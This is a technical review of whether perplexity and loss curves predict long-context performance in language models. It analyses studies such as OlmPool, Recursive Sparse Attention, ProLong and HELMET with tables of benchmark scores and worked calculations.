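The highest and lowest LongPPL in the pool, 5.21 and 3.41, correspond to a difference of 0.42 nats per key token. In the government reports Qiao and colleagues examined, 1.42% of tokens were key tokens. At that rate, the difference would change the average loss by 0.006 nats. Even at 10%, the upper limit Fang and colleagues give for the share of tokens in such reports that depend strongly on distant text, the change would be only 0.04 nats. The plot of pretraining losses in the April 2026 version of *Cracks in the Foundation* runs from about 2.12 to 2.20, a range of 0.08 nats, so small differences in ordinary prediction can easily outweigh the effect of distant text.

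Pretraining loss is also limited because it is measured on sequences of at most 8K tokens. For example, two of the models were pretrained on sequences of 4,096 tokens and differ only in that one has sliding windows of 4,096 tokens. During pretraining, such a window covers the entire sequence and changes nothing, so the two models should have had practically the same loss. After extension, the one without windows scored 42.9 on HELMET and the one with windows scored 35.0, a difference that no measurement on short text could have predicted.

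QK norm does affect pretraining, but its effect on loss can still be tiny. Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues (2025), in *Rope to Nope and Back Again*, compared three 8-billion-parameter models that they pretrained on 750 billion tokens and then trained to follow instructions, partly on 64K-token inputs:

| Model | Validation loss | MMLU | Needle score at 64K, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 1.52 | 48.6 | 9.82 |
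| RoPE with QK norm | 1.53 | 48.2 | 7.93 |
| No position encoding | 1.58 | 47.6 | 9.03 |

QK norm raised the loss by only 0.01 but lowered the needle score by almost two points. The model without position encoding had the highest loss, yet it was better at retrieval than the model with QK norm.

Yang and colleagues suggest that QK norm makes attention too even. The attention score for an earlier token depends partly on the sizes of the query and key, and QK norm discards that information by rescaling them. The scores then lie closer together, so one relevant token stands out less.

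A simple calculation shows why this might matter only on long inputs. Suppose the score for one relevant token is higher by s than the scores for n other tokens, which are all equal. By the softmax formula, its share of the attention is exp(s) / (exp(s) + n):

| Lead in score | 4,096 other tokens | 32,768 | 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 83% | 71% |
| 9 | 66% | 20% | 11% |

A token whose attention logit is 9 higher than every other token's still gets most of the attention at a typical pretraining length, but only about a ninth of it at 64K tokens. A model could therefore do well throughout pretraining and still struggle to find a single fact after its context window is extended.

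Measurements of attention support part of this account. In needle tests, Yang and colleagues found that the model with QK norm paid the least attention to the needle and the most to irrelevant text. It also had a much weaker attention sink. The OlmPool researchers likewise found that QK norm reduced attention to the needle and weakened sinks. Across their models, stronger sinks correlated with better long-context scores (R² = 0.38). This correlation is consistent with the idea that sinks keep surplus attention away from irrelevant text, but it does not show that they improve retrieval.

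The two studies disagree about whether QK norm makes attention more even. The OlmPool researchers report that QK norm lowers the entropy of attention, which means attention is spread less evenly. They also found at most a slight correlation between attention to the needle and benchmark scores. QK norm clearly harms retrieval in both studies, but how it does so is uncertain.

### Longer training did not close the gaps

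To check whether more training on long text would remove the differences, the researchers extended three designs (Llama 3, Olmo 3 and the worst in the pool) with 1 billion, 10 billion and 50 billion tokens. All three improved, but the gaps between them stayed about the same. The worst design did less well after 50 billion tokens than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

They also extended two designs, one similar to Olmo 3 and one that was the worst in the pool, after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The gap between them was smallest at 70 billion and fairly consistent from 140 billion onward. In a third check, they extended three designs with YaRN in two stages, first at 32K and then at 64K. Scores were lower than with the main recipe, but the designs ranked in the same order.

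A developer could therefore learn more from a trial extension early in pretraining than from watching the loss. The evidence is limited, however, because each check covered only two or three designs. All the models were about the same size, and most had far less pretraining than a commercial model. They had no instruction training, and the researchers left out the HELMET tasks that need another model to grade long answers, so the results may not carry over to summarization. All the designs also shared one learning rate, which may have suited some better than others, though the researchers consider this unlikely to matter much.

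### Two controlled studies with opposite conclusions

*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* extended one base model in ten ways and concluded that perplexity is a good guide to long-context performance. OlmPool varied the architecture instead of the extension method, and its results suggest the opposite.

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do, because much of the correlation in the earlier study came from methods that had failed. OlmPool has no complete failures, and even its weakest model scored above 44 on RULER at 32K. Its R² of 0.29 for pretraining loss corresponds to an absolute correlation of about 0.54. Among the earlier study's five trained methods with exact attention, the absolute rank correlation between perplexity and RULER score was only 0.10.

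The narrow range of pretraining losses probably contributed too. They lie within about 0.08 nats of one another, while the ten extension methods spanned 0.92 nats. A narrow range is a less convincing explanation for the even weaker result with extension loss, because the plot of those losses runs from about 1.4 to 1.7, although a few models could account for most of that spread.

Varying the architecture also makes loss harder to interpret. The ten methods all started from the same Llama 2 model, so any difference in perplexity came from the extension. OlmPool's models already differed in architecture before extension, and some design changes may help ordinary prediction while harming retrieval. For example, the researchers gave some models with shared heads larger layers elsewhere to keep total parameter counts similar.

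The timing of a perplexity measurement and the text used seem to matter at least as much. All ten versions of Llama 2 were the same model before extension, so their perplexity at that point could not have predicted which would do best. Even after extension, perplexity at 4K did not help predict RULER scores at 32K. The rank correlation was +0.13, calculated from the study's results. LM-Infinite and NTK scaling without further training tied for the lowest perplexity at 4K, 6.30, but were among the four methods that did worst on RULER at 32K.

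OlmPool's perplexities on held-out text come from before extension, so they resemble the 4K figures more than the 32K figures that predicted task scores in the earlier study. The loss at the end of extension includes long inputs, but it averages over all positions in a mixture of training documents. A fairer comparison would score the extended models on the same books at 32K. The researchers have released 38 checkpoints of each model, so others could run this test. If perplexity at 32K still predicted task scores poorly, the differences in architecture would be the most likely reason.

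## Perplexity and task scores at a million tokens

Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 with a context window of up to 1 million tokens. According to Google's *What is a long context window?*, the original goal was 128,000 tokens until one of the research leads suggested a million. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis reported that the model found the needle 99% of the time in inputs of up to 1 million tokens, and that Google had tested up to 10 million in its research. Given a grammar manual for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, in its input, the model also learned to translate into the language.

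In April 2025, Meta claimed a window of 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) supports the claim mainly with a needle test and a plot of the model's loss over 10 million tokens of code. Meta had trained the model on inputs of 256K tokens, so the claimed window was nearly 40 times as long. Few users could check the claim at launch, when the companies hosting Scout accepted at most 128,000 or 328,000 tokens (Willison, *Initial impressions of Llama 4*).

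Needle tests leave out much of what people want models to do with a long input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) inserted unrelated essays into short problems, between the necessary information and the question. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, could still retrieve the information but solved far fewer problems. Much of the decline came within the first 7K tokens.

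### Why a cumulative loss keeps falling

Meta plotted the cumulative loss, which is the average over all tokens up to a given position t:

cumulative loss at t = (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + lossₜ) / t

The running average of the loss falls whenever the newest tokens have a lower loss than the average so far, even if the model stopped benefiting from additional text much earlier.

A model's cumulative loss can keep falling as the text gets longer even if the model can use only the last 256K tokens. Suppose its loss averages 0.60 nats per token over the first 256K tokens of a code collection, because the early tokens have little context, and stays at 0.50 after that. The cumulative loss, averaged over all tokens so far, is then 0.60 at 256K, 0.526 at 1 million and 0.503 at 10 million.

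The same averaging hides problems late in the input. If this model's loss rose from 0.50 back to 0.60 for the last million tokens, the cumulative loss at 10 million would be only 0.01 nats higher. A falling cumulative curve is therefore good evidence that the model has not broken down for long stretches, but weak evidence that it uses the whole input. Plotting the loss at each position separately, or scoring the same tokens with short and long context, would be more informative.

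### Llama 4 on stories, documents and code

Independent testers soon found that Llama 4 had trouble at much shorter lengths. Fiction.liveBench asks about characters and events in stories, and its questions often require inference. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) gives the results at 120,000 tokens: 15.6% for Scout, 28.1% for the larger Llama 4 Maverick and 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to the research group Epoch AI, the benchmark has only 36 questions about 30 stories. With so few questions, chance could explain the gap between the two Llama models, but not the gap between them and Gemini.

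Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, replied that hosting companies needed several days to get their implementations working properly. That may explain some of the early results, but *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), published almost a year later, also found a steep decline. Scout's score on questions about documents fell from 68.3 at 32K tokens to 49.9 at 128K, and Maverick's fell from 86.5 to 63.9. The rate at which Scout invented answers rose from 44% to 52%. Some other models lost only a few points.

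All these lengths are well within the 256K-token length that Meta used in training, so Scout's problem here was not extrapolation to unfamiliar lengths, which a loss curve over 10 million tokens is meant to test.

Scores were better on questions about code. *LongCodeBench* (Rando, Kyuragi and colleagues, 2025) turned discussions about software projects into multiple-choice questions and gave models the whole project as input. Scout answered 66.4% correctly at 32K tokens and 76.0% at 1 million. The increase doesn't show that longer inputs helped, because each length had different projects and the longest had only 50 questions. But Scout's score showed no sign of a decline, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's barely changed (67.3% and 66.0%). The researchers removed questions that GPT-4 could answer without seeing the code, though other models may have known some of the answers. A second test asked for working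 bug fixes. Scout produced none at any length, so its results there can't be used to judge the effect of length.

Tasks that require combining information from many documents appear to be harder at these lengths. In *CorpusQA* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2 at 128K tokens and 50.7 at 1 million, while the open model MiniMax-M1 scored 11.6 at 1 million. *SCOUT* (2026; unrelated to Meta's model) also found that leading models' accuracy fell sharply between 256K and more than 1 million tokens, and it proposes an alternative to reading a whole text at once.

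### Seven versions of one model

Testing whether perplexity reveals such declines requires perplexity and task scores for the same models at the same input lengths. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for seven versions of Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on inputs of up to 32K tokens. The researchers trained all seven versions further, but never on inputs longer than 32K tokens.

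The versions differ in which earlier tokens the model attends to. With full attention, it attends to all of them. DSA uses a small additional network to pick individual tokens, and MoBA picks whole blocks of 128. RecSA, the researchers' method, arranges the text in a tree, attends to up to 4,096 tokens directly, and uses summaries for the rest. At 1 million tokens, RecSA attends to about 11,600 tokens and summaries, or 1.2% of the input length, and the researchers set the same limit for DSA and MoBA.

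Full attention, DSA and MoBA also need a way to handle positions beyond 32K, and the researchers tested each with two methods, YaRN and DCA. YaRN slows RoPE's rotations. DCA divides the text into chunks and renumbers positions so that no two tokens appear more than 32,768 positions apart. RecSA uses its own numbering, which keeps all distances below 4,096.

The table gives perplexity on books first and the RULER score second:

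| Version | 32K | 131K | 262K | 524K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecSA | 11.24 / 94.7 | 10.87 / 83.3 | 11.00 / 75.9 | 11.08 / 69.7 | 11.12 / 60.5 |
| Full attention + DCA | 11.17 / 94.6 | 11.27 / 78.5 | 12.20 / 68.4 | 13.39 / 58.0 | 14.57 / 40.0 |
| DSA + DCA | 11.15 / 95.2 | 11.32 / 77.5 | 12.35 / 65.7 | 13.67 / 55.2 | 15.01 / 36.8 |
| MoBA + DCA | 12.11 / 81.8 | 12.87 / 37.9 | 14.85 / 23.8 | 17.12 / 18.1 | 19.18 / 12.5 |
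| DSA + YaRN | 11.15 / 95.3 | 11.81 / 80.5 | 15.23 / 57.1 | 25.88 / 18.8 | 54.42 / 6.0 |
| Full attention + YaRN | 11.17 / 94.5 | 11.81 / 80.0 | 16.96 / 48.3 | 60.94 / 3.6 | 211.33 / 1.6 |
| MoBA + YaRN | 12.11 / 81.6 | 13.51 / 31.9 | 20.43 / 5.1 | 122.30 / 0.9 | 414.69 / 1.0 |

Perplexity clearly reveals the complete failures. By 524K tokens, full attention with YaRN has a perplexity of 61 and almost no correct answers.

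Perplexity barely reflects RecSA's decline. Between 32K and 131K tokens, RecSA's perplexity improves while its RULER score falls by 11 points. Between 131K and 1 million, its loss rises by 0.023 nats while its score falls by almost 23 points. MoBA with DCA may be the clearest example. Between 32K and 131K, its perplexity rises by only 6%, but its RULER score falls by more than half. On the five needle tasks that hide facts in ordinary web text, its scores drop from 65–91% to 12–20%.

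Perplexity does better when the comparison is between versions at one length. These are the rank correlations between perplexity and RULER score, calculated from the table, where −1 means that lower perplexity always goes with a higher score:

| Versions included | 131K | 262K | 524K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | −0.70 | −0.89 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Without the two MoBA versions | −0.15 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

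At 1 million tokens, the two measures rank the versions identically. RecSA and the three DCA versions are also in the same order on both measures at every length from 262K up, so the agreement isn't only due to YaRN's failure. Between 131K and 1 million tokens, RecSA's lead over full attention with DCA grows from 0.04 to 0.27 nats, and from 4.8 to 20.5 points on RULER.

Perplexity can therefore fail to reflect a gradual decline in one model and still indicate which of two models is better, though seemingly only when their perplexities differ widely. At 131K, where perplexity ranks models poorly, the five versions without MoBA are within 0.083 nats of one another. The controlled study of extension methods found almost no relation between perplexity and RULER scores among five methods within 0.027 nats of one another. The seven versions here also share a base model, a tokenizer and most of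 their training data, so their perplexities are easier to compare than those of unrelated models.

At 131K, full attention has lower perplexity with DCA than with YaRN (11.27 against 11.81), but a lower RULER score (78.5 against 80.0). The 1.5-point difference in RULER scores is probably too small to mean much, since with 56 samples for each of the 13 tasks, the average score has a standard error of up to 1.3 points. DSA also has lower perplexity with DCA, but its RULER score is 3 points higher with YaRN. Without further training, however, Qwen3-4B scores slightly higher with DCA (66.1) than with YaRN (65.0). YaRN's advantage may be limited to certain tasks. On a needle task with several labels, all three models got nine more of the 56 answers right with YaRN.

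### Nine books, different pages

RecSA's flat perplexity is also harder to interpret than it looks, because the average at each length covers different text. Wang and colleagues took the first million tokens of each of nine books and scored the last 32K of those tokens, the last 131K, and so on up to the full million. The 131K-token window therefore begins about 869,000 tokens into each book, while the million-token window begins on the first page.

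*L²M* (2025) explains why this matters. A model's average loss has two parts:

average loss = entropy of the text + the model's own error

The entropy is the uncertainty that even a perfect predictor would have. In experiments on artificial data with known entropy, differences between models were harder to see in the loss than in the error alone. The entropy of real books is unknown. If the earlier pages are slightly easier to predict, they could hide an increase in RecSA's error at 1 million tokens, and if they are harder, they could account for the whole 0.023 nats.

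Comparing versions at the same length avoids this problem, and so would scoring the same tokens with short and long context. Every window ends at the millionth token, so all windows include the last 32K tokens of each book, which would provide about 295,000 scored tokens for such a test.

The nine books are a small and unusual sample, even though they contain far more text than the ten documents in the CEPE comparison at 128K. They include the King James Bible, a manual of machine-shop practice, an abridgment of debates in Congress, Robert Browning's collected poems and Casanova's memoirs, but no novel. The researchers excluded books that overlapped with their own training data. The Bible was almost certainly in Qwen3-4B's original training data, though, and the model may be able to predict parts of it from memory. A sign test would show a consistent advantage only if one version won on at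 least eight of the nine books. RecSA's lead of 0.27 nats at 1 million tokens is large enough that it probably won on that many, but its lead of 0.04 nats at 131K could come from one or two books.

### Does RULER get harder as it gets longer?

A falling RULER score might mean that the test has become harder, not that the model has become worse at using its input. Strong models can still do nearly all of the test at lengths up to 128K tokens. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) lists Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores as 96.7 at 4K and 94.4 at 128K. Gemini's score of 65.1 at 256K is poor evidence that the test gets harder, because it comes from a separate run in which the model often refused to answer.

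Some of the tasks do change, however. When Wang and colleagues lengthened the inputs, they had to add more near-identical needles to one retrieval task, and more irrelevant paragraphs to the questions about articles. From 524K on, one question set no longer had enough paragraphs, so they repeated some. In the common-words task, the model has to find the most frequent words in a list that fills the entire input. These are RecSA's scores on some of the tasks:

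| Task | 131K | 262K | 524K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needle (average of three tasks) | 100 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| Variable tracking | 99.6 | 99.6 | 100 | 95.0 |
| All the values for one label | 92.0 | 80.4 | 68.8 | 54.7 |
| One needle among many similar ones | 76.8 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 25.0 |
| Questions about articles (average of two tasks) | 51.8 | 42.9 | 37.5 | 18.8 |
| Most common words | 84.8 | 79.3 | 57.0 | 23.1 |

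RecSA's average falls 23 points between 131K and 1 million tokens. The two tasks with many similar needles, the two question sets and the common-words task account for about 70% of that fall. On the other eight tasks, the average falls from 97.5 to 86.8. Much of the overall decline may therefore reflect harder tasks, but not all of it. When RecSA has to give all the values for one label, its score falls from 92% to 55%, even though it needs the same few facts at every length and only the surrounding text grows.

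Even when a task gets harder, the model's limits also affect its score. At 1 million tokens, RecSA's score on the common-words task rose from 23.1 to 60.0 when the researchers let it attend to about 1.7 times as many tokens and summaries.

The scores for single tasks at this length are very rough, because each rests on only 16 samples. The standard error of a 50% score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125

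or 12.5 points. The average is more reliable. Even if all 13 tasks had scores of 50%, its standard error would be 12.5/√13, or 3.5 points. RecSA's 23-point decline is therefore real, as is its 20-point lead over full attention with DCA. The difference between full attention and DSA, both with DCA (40.0 and 36.8), could be chance.

RULER scores may also overstate the long-context ability of all these models. Most of their further training consisted of finding records hidden in books and code or answering questions about documents, tasks that closely resemble those in the test.

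### The same models on whole novels

Wang and colleagues also used 229 multiple-choice questions about 58 novels from the InfiniteBench benchmark. The novels' characters have been renamed, which makes it harder for a model to answer from memory. RecSA answered 74.7% correctly for novels of up to 131K tokens, 66.0% for those between 131K and 262K, and 55.0% for those between 262K and 524K. The size of the decline is uncertain because each group has different novels and the longest group has only 40 questions. But as on RULER, RecSA's scores fall over a range of lengths in which its perplexity changes by only 2%.

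The differences between methods mostly disappeared. RecSA got 66.8% of all the questions right, full attention with DCA 62.4%, and InfiniteHiP, another method that reads only part of the text, 66.4%. InfiniteHiP was one answer behind RecSA, although its RULER score at 262K was 18 points lower. InfiniteHiP has no valid perplexity to compare, because later tokens can influence what it selects for earlier ones. For novels between 131K and 262K tokens, RecSA gave only two more correct answers out of 106 than full attention with DCA, although its perplexity at 262K was 10% lower.

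## Judging models by tasks instead of perplexity

A group at Princeton compared CEPE with other methods by perplexity on ten documents, but soon stopped relying on perplexity. The group chose the training recipe for a later model, ProLong, by its scores on tasks such as answering questions about books. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind that recipe. In several of them, perplexity or a retrieval test would have led to a different choice.

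In most of the experiments, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which accepts 8K tokens, on 5 billion tokens in sequences of 64K. They then tuned it on a collection of short conversations so that it would follow instructions, and tested it at 32K and 64K. The tests covered six kinds of task:

- recall, or looking up a value in a long file of random labels and values
- answering questions from a large set of Wikipedia passages
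- re-ranking, or sorting search results by relevance
- learning to classify text from many examples
- answering questions about books
- summarizing legal documents

### Choices that perplexity or recall would have changed

Perplexity and task scores diverged most clearly when the researchers varied the share of long documents in the training text. Perplexity on the last 32K tokens of 64K-token PG-19 texts fell as that share rose, but the average task score was highest with 60% long documents and clearly lower with 100%. All the perplexities were between 7.5 and 8.2, a difference in loss of at most 0.09 nats, and the task averages were between 48 and 56.

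This is weaker evidence against perplexity than it seems. The long documents were a mix of books and code, so adding more of them also gave the model more practice at predicting books, which should lower its perplexity on PG-19 even if it gets no better at using distant text. Before instruction tuning, scores on recall and the Wikipedia questions were also better with high proportions of long documents. They fell sharply only after tuning, possibly because a model trained on nothing but long documents is a poor starting point for it. Perplexity may therefore have been a fair guide to the base model's performance but a poor guide to how it would perform after tuning.

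The recall task would have misled the researchers too. A longer 2024 version of the paper, by Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024), includes further experiments. In each pair below, the first option has better recall and the second has the better average:

| Decision | Option | Recall | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long training documents | Code only | 99.2 | 52.3 |
| | Half code, half books | 96.0 | 54.6 |
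| Short documents packed into one sequence | Attention across documents | 97.4 | 53.6 |
| | Attention within each document | 96.0 | 54.6 |
| Artificial long examples in instruction tuning | 10% | 70.3 | 53.9 |
| | None | 65.7 | 55.7 |

(The recall scores in the last pair are lower because they come from 512K-token inputs.)

Recall was a better guide to the average when a setting severely impaired the model. With Llama 3's original RoPE speeds, recall was 25.8 and the average was 29.1. Slowing the rotations raised recall to 81.3 and the average to 48.7, and slowing them further raised the scores to 96.0 and 54.6.

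A weakness of the averages is that a single task can determine which model scores higher. Restricting attention to one document at a time raised the re-ranking score from 20.4 to 29.4, but the model did about half a point worse on the other five tasks together. The mix of code and books beat code alone by 12.7 points on learning from examples, but by only 0.2 points on average across the other five. In both cases, a developer who cared mostly about other tasks could reasonably have chosen differently.

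The needle-in-a-haystack test could not have settled any of this. Gao and colleagues compared a Llama 3 model trained on an earlier group's data mix with two versions of Llama 3.1:

| Test | Llama 3 8B, earlier data mix | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recall | 95.8 | 99.4 | 100 |
| Wikipedia questions | 52.1 | 56.3 | 62.1 |
| Re-ranking | 23.1 | 37.0 | 49.2 |

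### Gains that appear only after instruction tuning

The earlier group had tested its data mix only with perplexity and the needle test. When Gao and colleagues trained a model on this mix and tested it at intervals, its scores on the Wikipedia questions and on re-ranking showed little or no clear improvement before instruction tuning. After tuning, the same checkpoints' scores rose steadily with more training. The researchers trained the model twice to check that the pattern held. Without tuning, the base model failed completely at book questions and summaries because it did not follow the instructions.

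Testing after tuning means that the scores depend on the tuning data as well. Gao and colleagues tuned the finished ProLong base model on three public collections of short conversations and instructions:

| Tuning data | Recall at 512K | Wikipedia questions | Learning from examples | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 65.7 | 58.1 | 80.3 | 55.7 |
| Tulu v2 | 61.5 | 45.4 | 81.8 | 49.1 |
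| ShareGPT | 40.5 | 47.5 | 79.6 | 45.2 |

The averages differed by more than 10 points, although the long-context training was identical. The best and worst sources of long documents differed by less than 4 points. A base model could therefore look bad because it was a poor match for one tuning set. Measuring perplexity on the base model avoids this problem, but people will mostly use the tuned model.

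### HELMET's seven categories

The tasks in these experiments came from HELMET, a benchmark built by largely the same group. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers of leading models mostly reported results on needle tests, sometimes with an arbitrary selection of other tasks, which made their models hard to compare.

The table lists HELMET's seven categories, with scores at 8K and 128K tokens for GPT-4o (the August 2024 version) and Llama 3.1 8B:

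| Category | How the input grows | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial recall tasks | More filler or more needles | 100 → 99.9 | 100 → 95.2 |
| Questions with retrieved passages | More passages | 73.9 → 70.2 | 70.8 → 59.5 |
| Answers with citations | More passages | 45.4 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 2.9 |
| Re-ranking | More passages | 86.9 → 50.0 | 67.0 → 14.0 |
| Learning from many examples | More examples | 82.6 → 86.3 | 71.3 → 83.9 |
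| Questions about long documents | More of the document | 41.8 → 59.3 | 25.2 → 43.2 |
| Summaries | More of the document | 28.3 → 43.2 | 21.3 → 27.0 |
| Average | | 65.5 → 64.8 | 56.0 → 46.5 |

GPT-4o's average on HELMET barely changes as inputs get longer, but its re-ranking score falls by 37 points. The average stays steady because three categories get easier with length. At 8K, HELMET cuts off most of a book, so the answer to a question may be missing from the input. Longer inputs also hold more examples, which make a classification task easier to learn. An average over tasks can hide a large loss, much as perplexity does, although HELMET publishes the scores for each category.

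To test base models, Yen and colleagues include two worked examples in most prompts to show what an answer should look like. With these examples, the base Llama 3.1 8B model's score rose from 77.3 to 98.0 on looking up values in a 128K-token file, and from 0.1 to 7.5 on re-ranking. But the May 2024 version of GPT-4o fell from 99.3 to 36.7 on the same lookup task when given the examples.

### How well needle tests predict other tasks

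Yen and colleagues calculated rank correlations between artificial and realistic tasks for 35 instruction-tuned models at 128K. The original needle test did not correlate above 0.8 with any realistic category, and RULER's average stayed below 0.85. The artificial tasks that best predicted realistic performance hid the needle among similar ones. Most models scored close to 100% or close to zero on the original needle test, so it could separate working models from broken ones but showed little else.

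The published scores of 22 models allow a closer look. The next table gives rank correlations calculated from those scores at 128K, first for all 22 models and then for the 14 that scored above 80 on HELMET's recall tasks:

| Predictor | Summaries, all 22 | Summaries, best 14 | Document questions, all 22 | Document questions, best 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall tasks | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.55 | −0.06 |
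| Questions with retrieved passages | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Recall loses nearly all its predictive value once the models that fail at it are excluded, just as perplexity did in the controlled study of extension methods. Part of the drop is due to the May version of GPT-4o, which had trouble with the two worked examples in the prompt. If its score from the prompt without examples were used instead, the correlations among the 14 models would be about 0.3, which is still low.

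Questions with retrieved passages are a much better test than needle-in-a-haystack tasks. HELMET surrounds the passage containing the answer with Wikipedia passages that a search engine found for the same question but that do not contain the answer. The model has to pick the right passage from many plausible ones, whereas a needle stands out from the unrelated essays around it. These questions are also easy to grade and work with base models. Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* (2025) recommends them, along with the recall tasks, for quick tests during development.

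No single category can replace the rest, though. Citations and learning from examples correlated poorly with the other categories. Mistral Nemo scored 84.0 at learning from 128K tokens of examples, close to GPT-4o's 86.3, but only 14.6 on recall. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored only 28.1 at learning from examples but 57.3 on questions about documents.

### Is HELMET's ranking the right one?

Yen and colleagues argue that HELMET is more reliable than RULER partly because its rankings make more sense. RULER scores Gemini 1.5 Flash (86.6) above the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro (65.3), and Llama 3.1 8B (81.3) above the 70B version (75.8). HELMET reverses both rankings. But this argument assumes that larger models are better at long inputs, which the researchers rely on because a large human evaluation would be too expensive.

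A flaw in RULER may not explain the Gemini result. In the same set of tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro found the needle in the ordinary needle-in-a-haystack test only 45.3% of the time at 128K tokens, although Google had reported 99% at up to a million. In a separate series of needle tests, its score dropped from 96% at 32K to 34% at 64K. The abrupt drop may mean that the model was refusing to answer, as it did in the RULER run that Jamba's developers reported.

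ProLong's ranking against Llama 3.1 8B, which had 20 times as much long-context training, depends on the benchmark. At 128K tokens, Gao and colleagues report a HELMET average of 49.4 for ProLong and 46.5 for Llama. On RULER, ProLong scored 71.9 and Llama 81.3. The researchers had used six of HELMET's seven categories to make decisions while developing ProLong, and it beat Llama on all six. On the seventh, citations, ProLong scored 1.4 and Llama 2.9. Both citation scores are close to zero, so they are weak evidence of overfitting, but the RULER gap is large. The researchers acknowledge the risk of overfitting, but note that they never trained on HELMET's datasets and that ProLong did well on several other tests.

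One of those tests was NoCha, which uses recently published novels that should not be in any of the models' training data. A model reads a book, judges two contradictory claims about it, and succeeds only if it gets both right. For books under 75K tokens, ProLong succeeded on 28.4% of pairs and Llama 3.1 8B on 17.3%. These percentages fit a total of 81 pairs, with 23 successes for ProLong and 14 for Llama. Random guessing would give about 20, so neither model clearly did better than chance.

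HELMET also guards against memorized answers. Some of its novels have renamed characters, and its classification tasks replace meaningful labels with numbers. One set of Wikipedia questions covers only obscure subjects. These measures make memory less useful but can't rule out memorized answers, because a model may recognize a well-known plot even when the names are different.

### Grading and its errors

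Unlike perplexity, summarization tasks require a way to grade the model's output. Many benchmarks use ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Yen and colleagues found that ROUGE hardly distinguished good models from bad ones. On 128K-token legal cases, GPT-4o scored 23.8 and the tiny Llama 3.2 1B scored 22.0. One Mistral summary of a novel repeated a single sentence hundreds of times and still scored 12.3.

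HELMET uses GPT-4o as a grader instead. It splits the reference summary into separate claims and checks how many of them the model's summary supports (recall). It also checks how many of the summary's sentences the reference supports (precision). The score combines the two:

score = fluency × 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A summary's score is the harmonic mean of two fractions, the share of claims it covers and the share of its sentences that the reference supports, multiplied by fluency. Fluency is 1 for readable text and 0 for incoherent or repetitive text. If a readable summary covers 6 of 10 claims and the reference supports 4 of its 8 sentences, it scores 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 / 1.1, or about 55%. On the legal cases, GPT-4o scored 53.5 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 15.1.

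To check the grader, GPT-4o, the researchers compared its judgments with their own on ten summaries from each of two datasets. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect), ranged from 0.72 to 0.91. The summaries came from Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, so the check can't show whether GPT-4o is too generous to its own summaries.

Task scores are also noisy. HELMET uses only 100 examples for most book and document tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Across three runs at 128K, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 53.3 on multiple-choice questions about novels, with a standard deviation of 8.0. Many of the single-task differences between ProLong's training recipes are smaller than this. Measuring perplexity on enough documents can reveal much smaller differences, which helps developers compare nearly identical models.

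Another drawback is the computing time that task evaluations require. Running HELMET at every length on a 70-billion-parameter model takes hundreds of GPU hours, according to Hugging Face, though developers can compare their results with published scores for 59 models without rerunning them. For smaller models, training probably takes more GPU time than testing. The first 20 billion tokens of ProLong's training took 2,200 GPU hours, so each 5-billion-token experiment would have taken roughly 550.

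By April 2025, the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 and AI21's Jamba 1.6 had adopted HELMET. That month, Meta still relied mainly on a needle test and a loss curve to evaluate Llama 4 on long contexts.

### Separating long-context ability from general ability

A high score at 128K may only mean that a model is good at the task. One way to correct for this is to measure how much the score changes from a short input to a long one:

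relative change = (score at long length − score at short length) / score at short length

On HELMET's questions with retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 70B scored 74.0 at 8K and 69.5 at 64K, a relative fall of 6.1%. ProLong went from 67.4 to 65.7, a relative fall of 2.5%. The larger Llama model is still the better choice for answering questions at 64K. But ProLong loses less as the input grows, which is more relevant to a researcher comparing how well the context extensions worked.

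The correction fails if the task changes with length. For GPT-4o's answers about long documents, the formula gives a gain of 42%, mostly because the shorter inputs leave out much of each document. A model that scores badly at every length can also get a good result, because its score has little room to fall.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* avoids the first difficulty by using the same problems at every length, much as the long-short difference uses the same tokens. The researchers varied only the length of the essays inserted into each problem. They also asked the models to recite the problem's information and question word for word, and counted any wrong character as a failure.

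With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, as many as with short inputs, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. The effect was larger on an artificial task in which the model reads the values of 50 variables and adds three of them. With only 7,000 tokens, Llama's accuracy fell by 59% from a baseline of 96%, while its recitation score fell by 8%.

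The essays between the information and the question might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space. These are the changes in score, in percentage points, for three commercial models with 30,000 tokens of it:

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | −7.0 | −6.0 | +6.2 |
| General knowledge | −1.0 | −67.6 | −3.9 |
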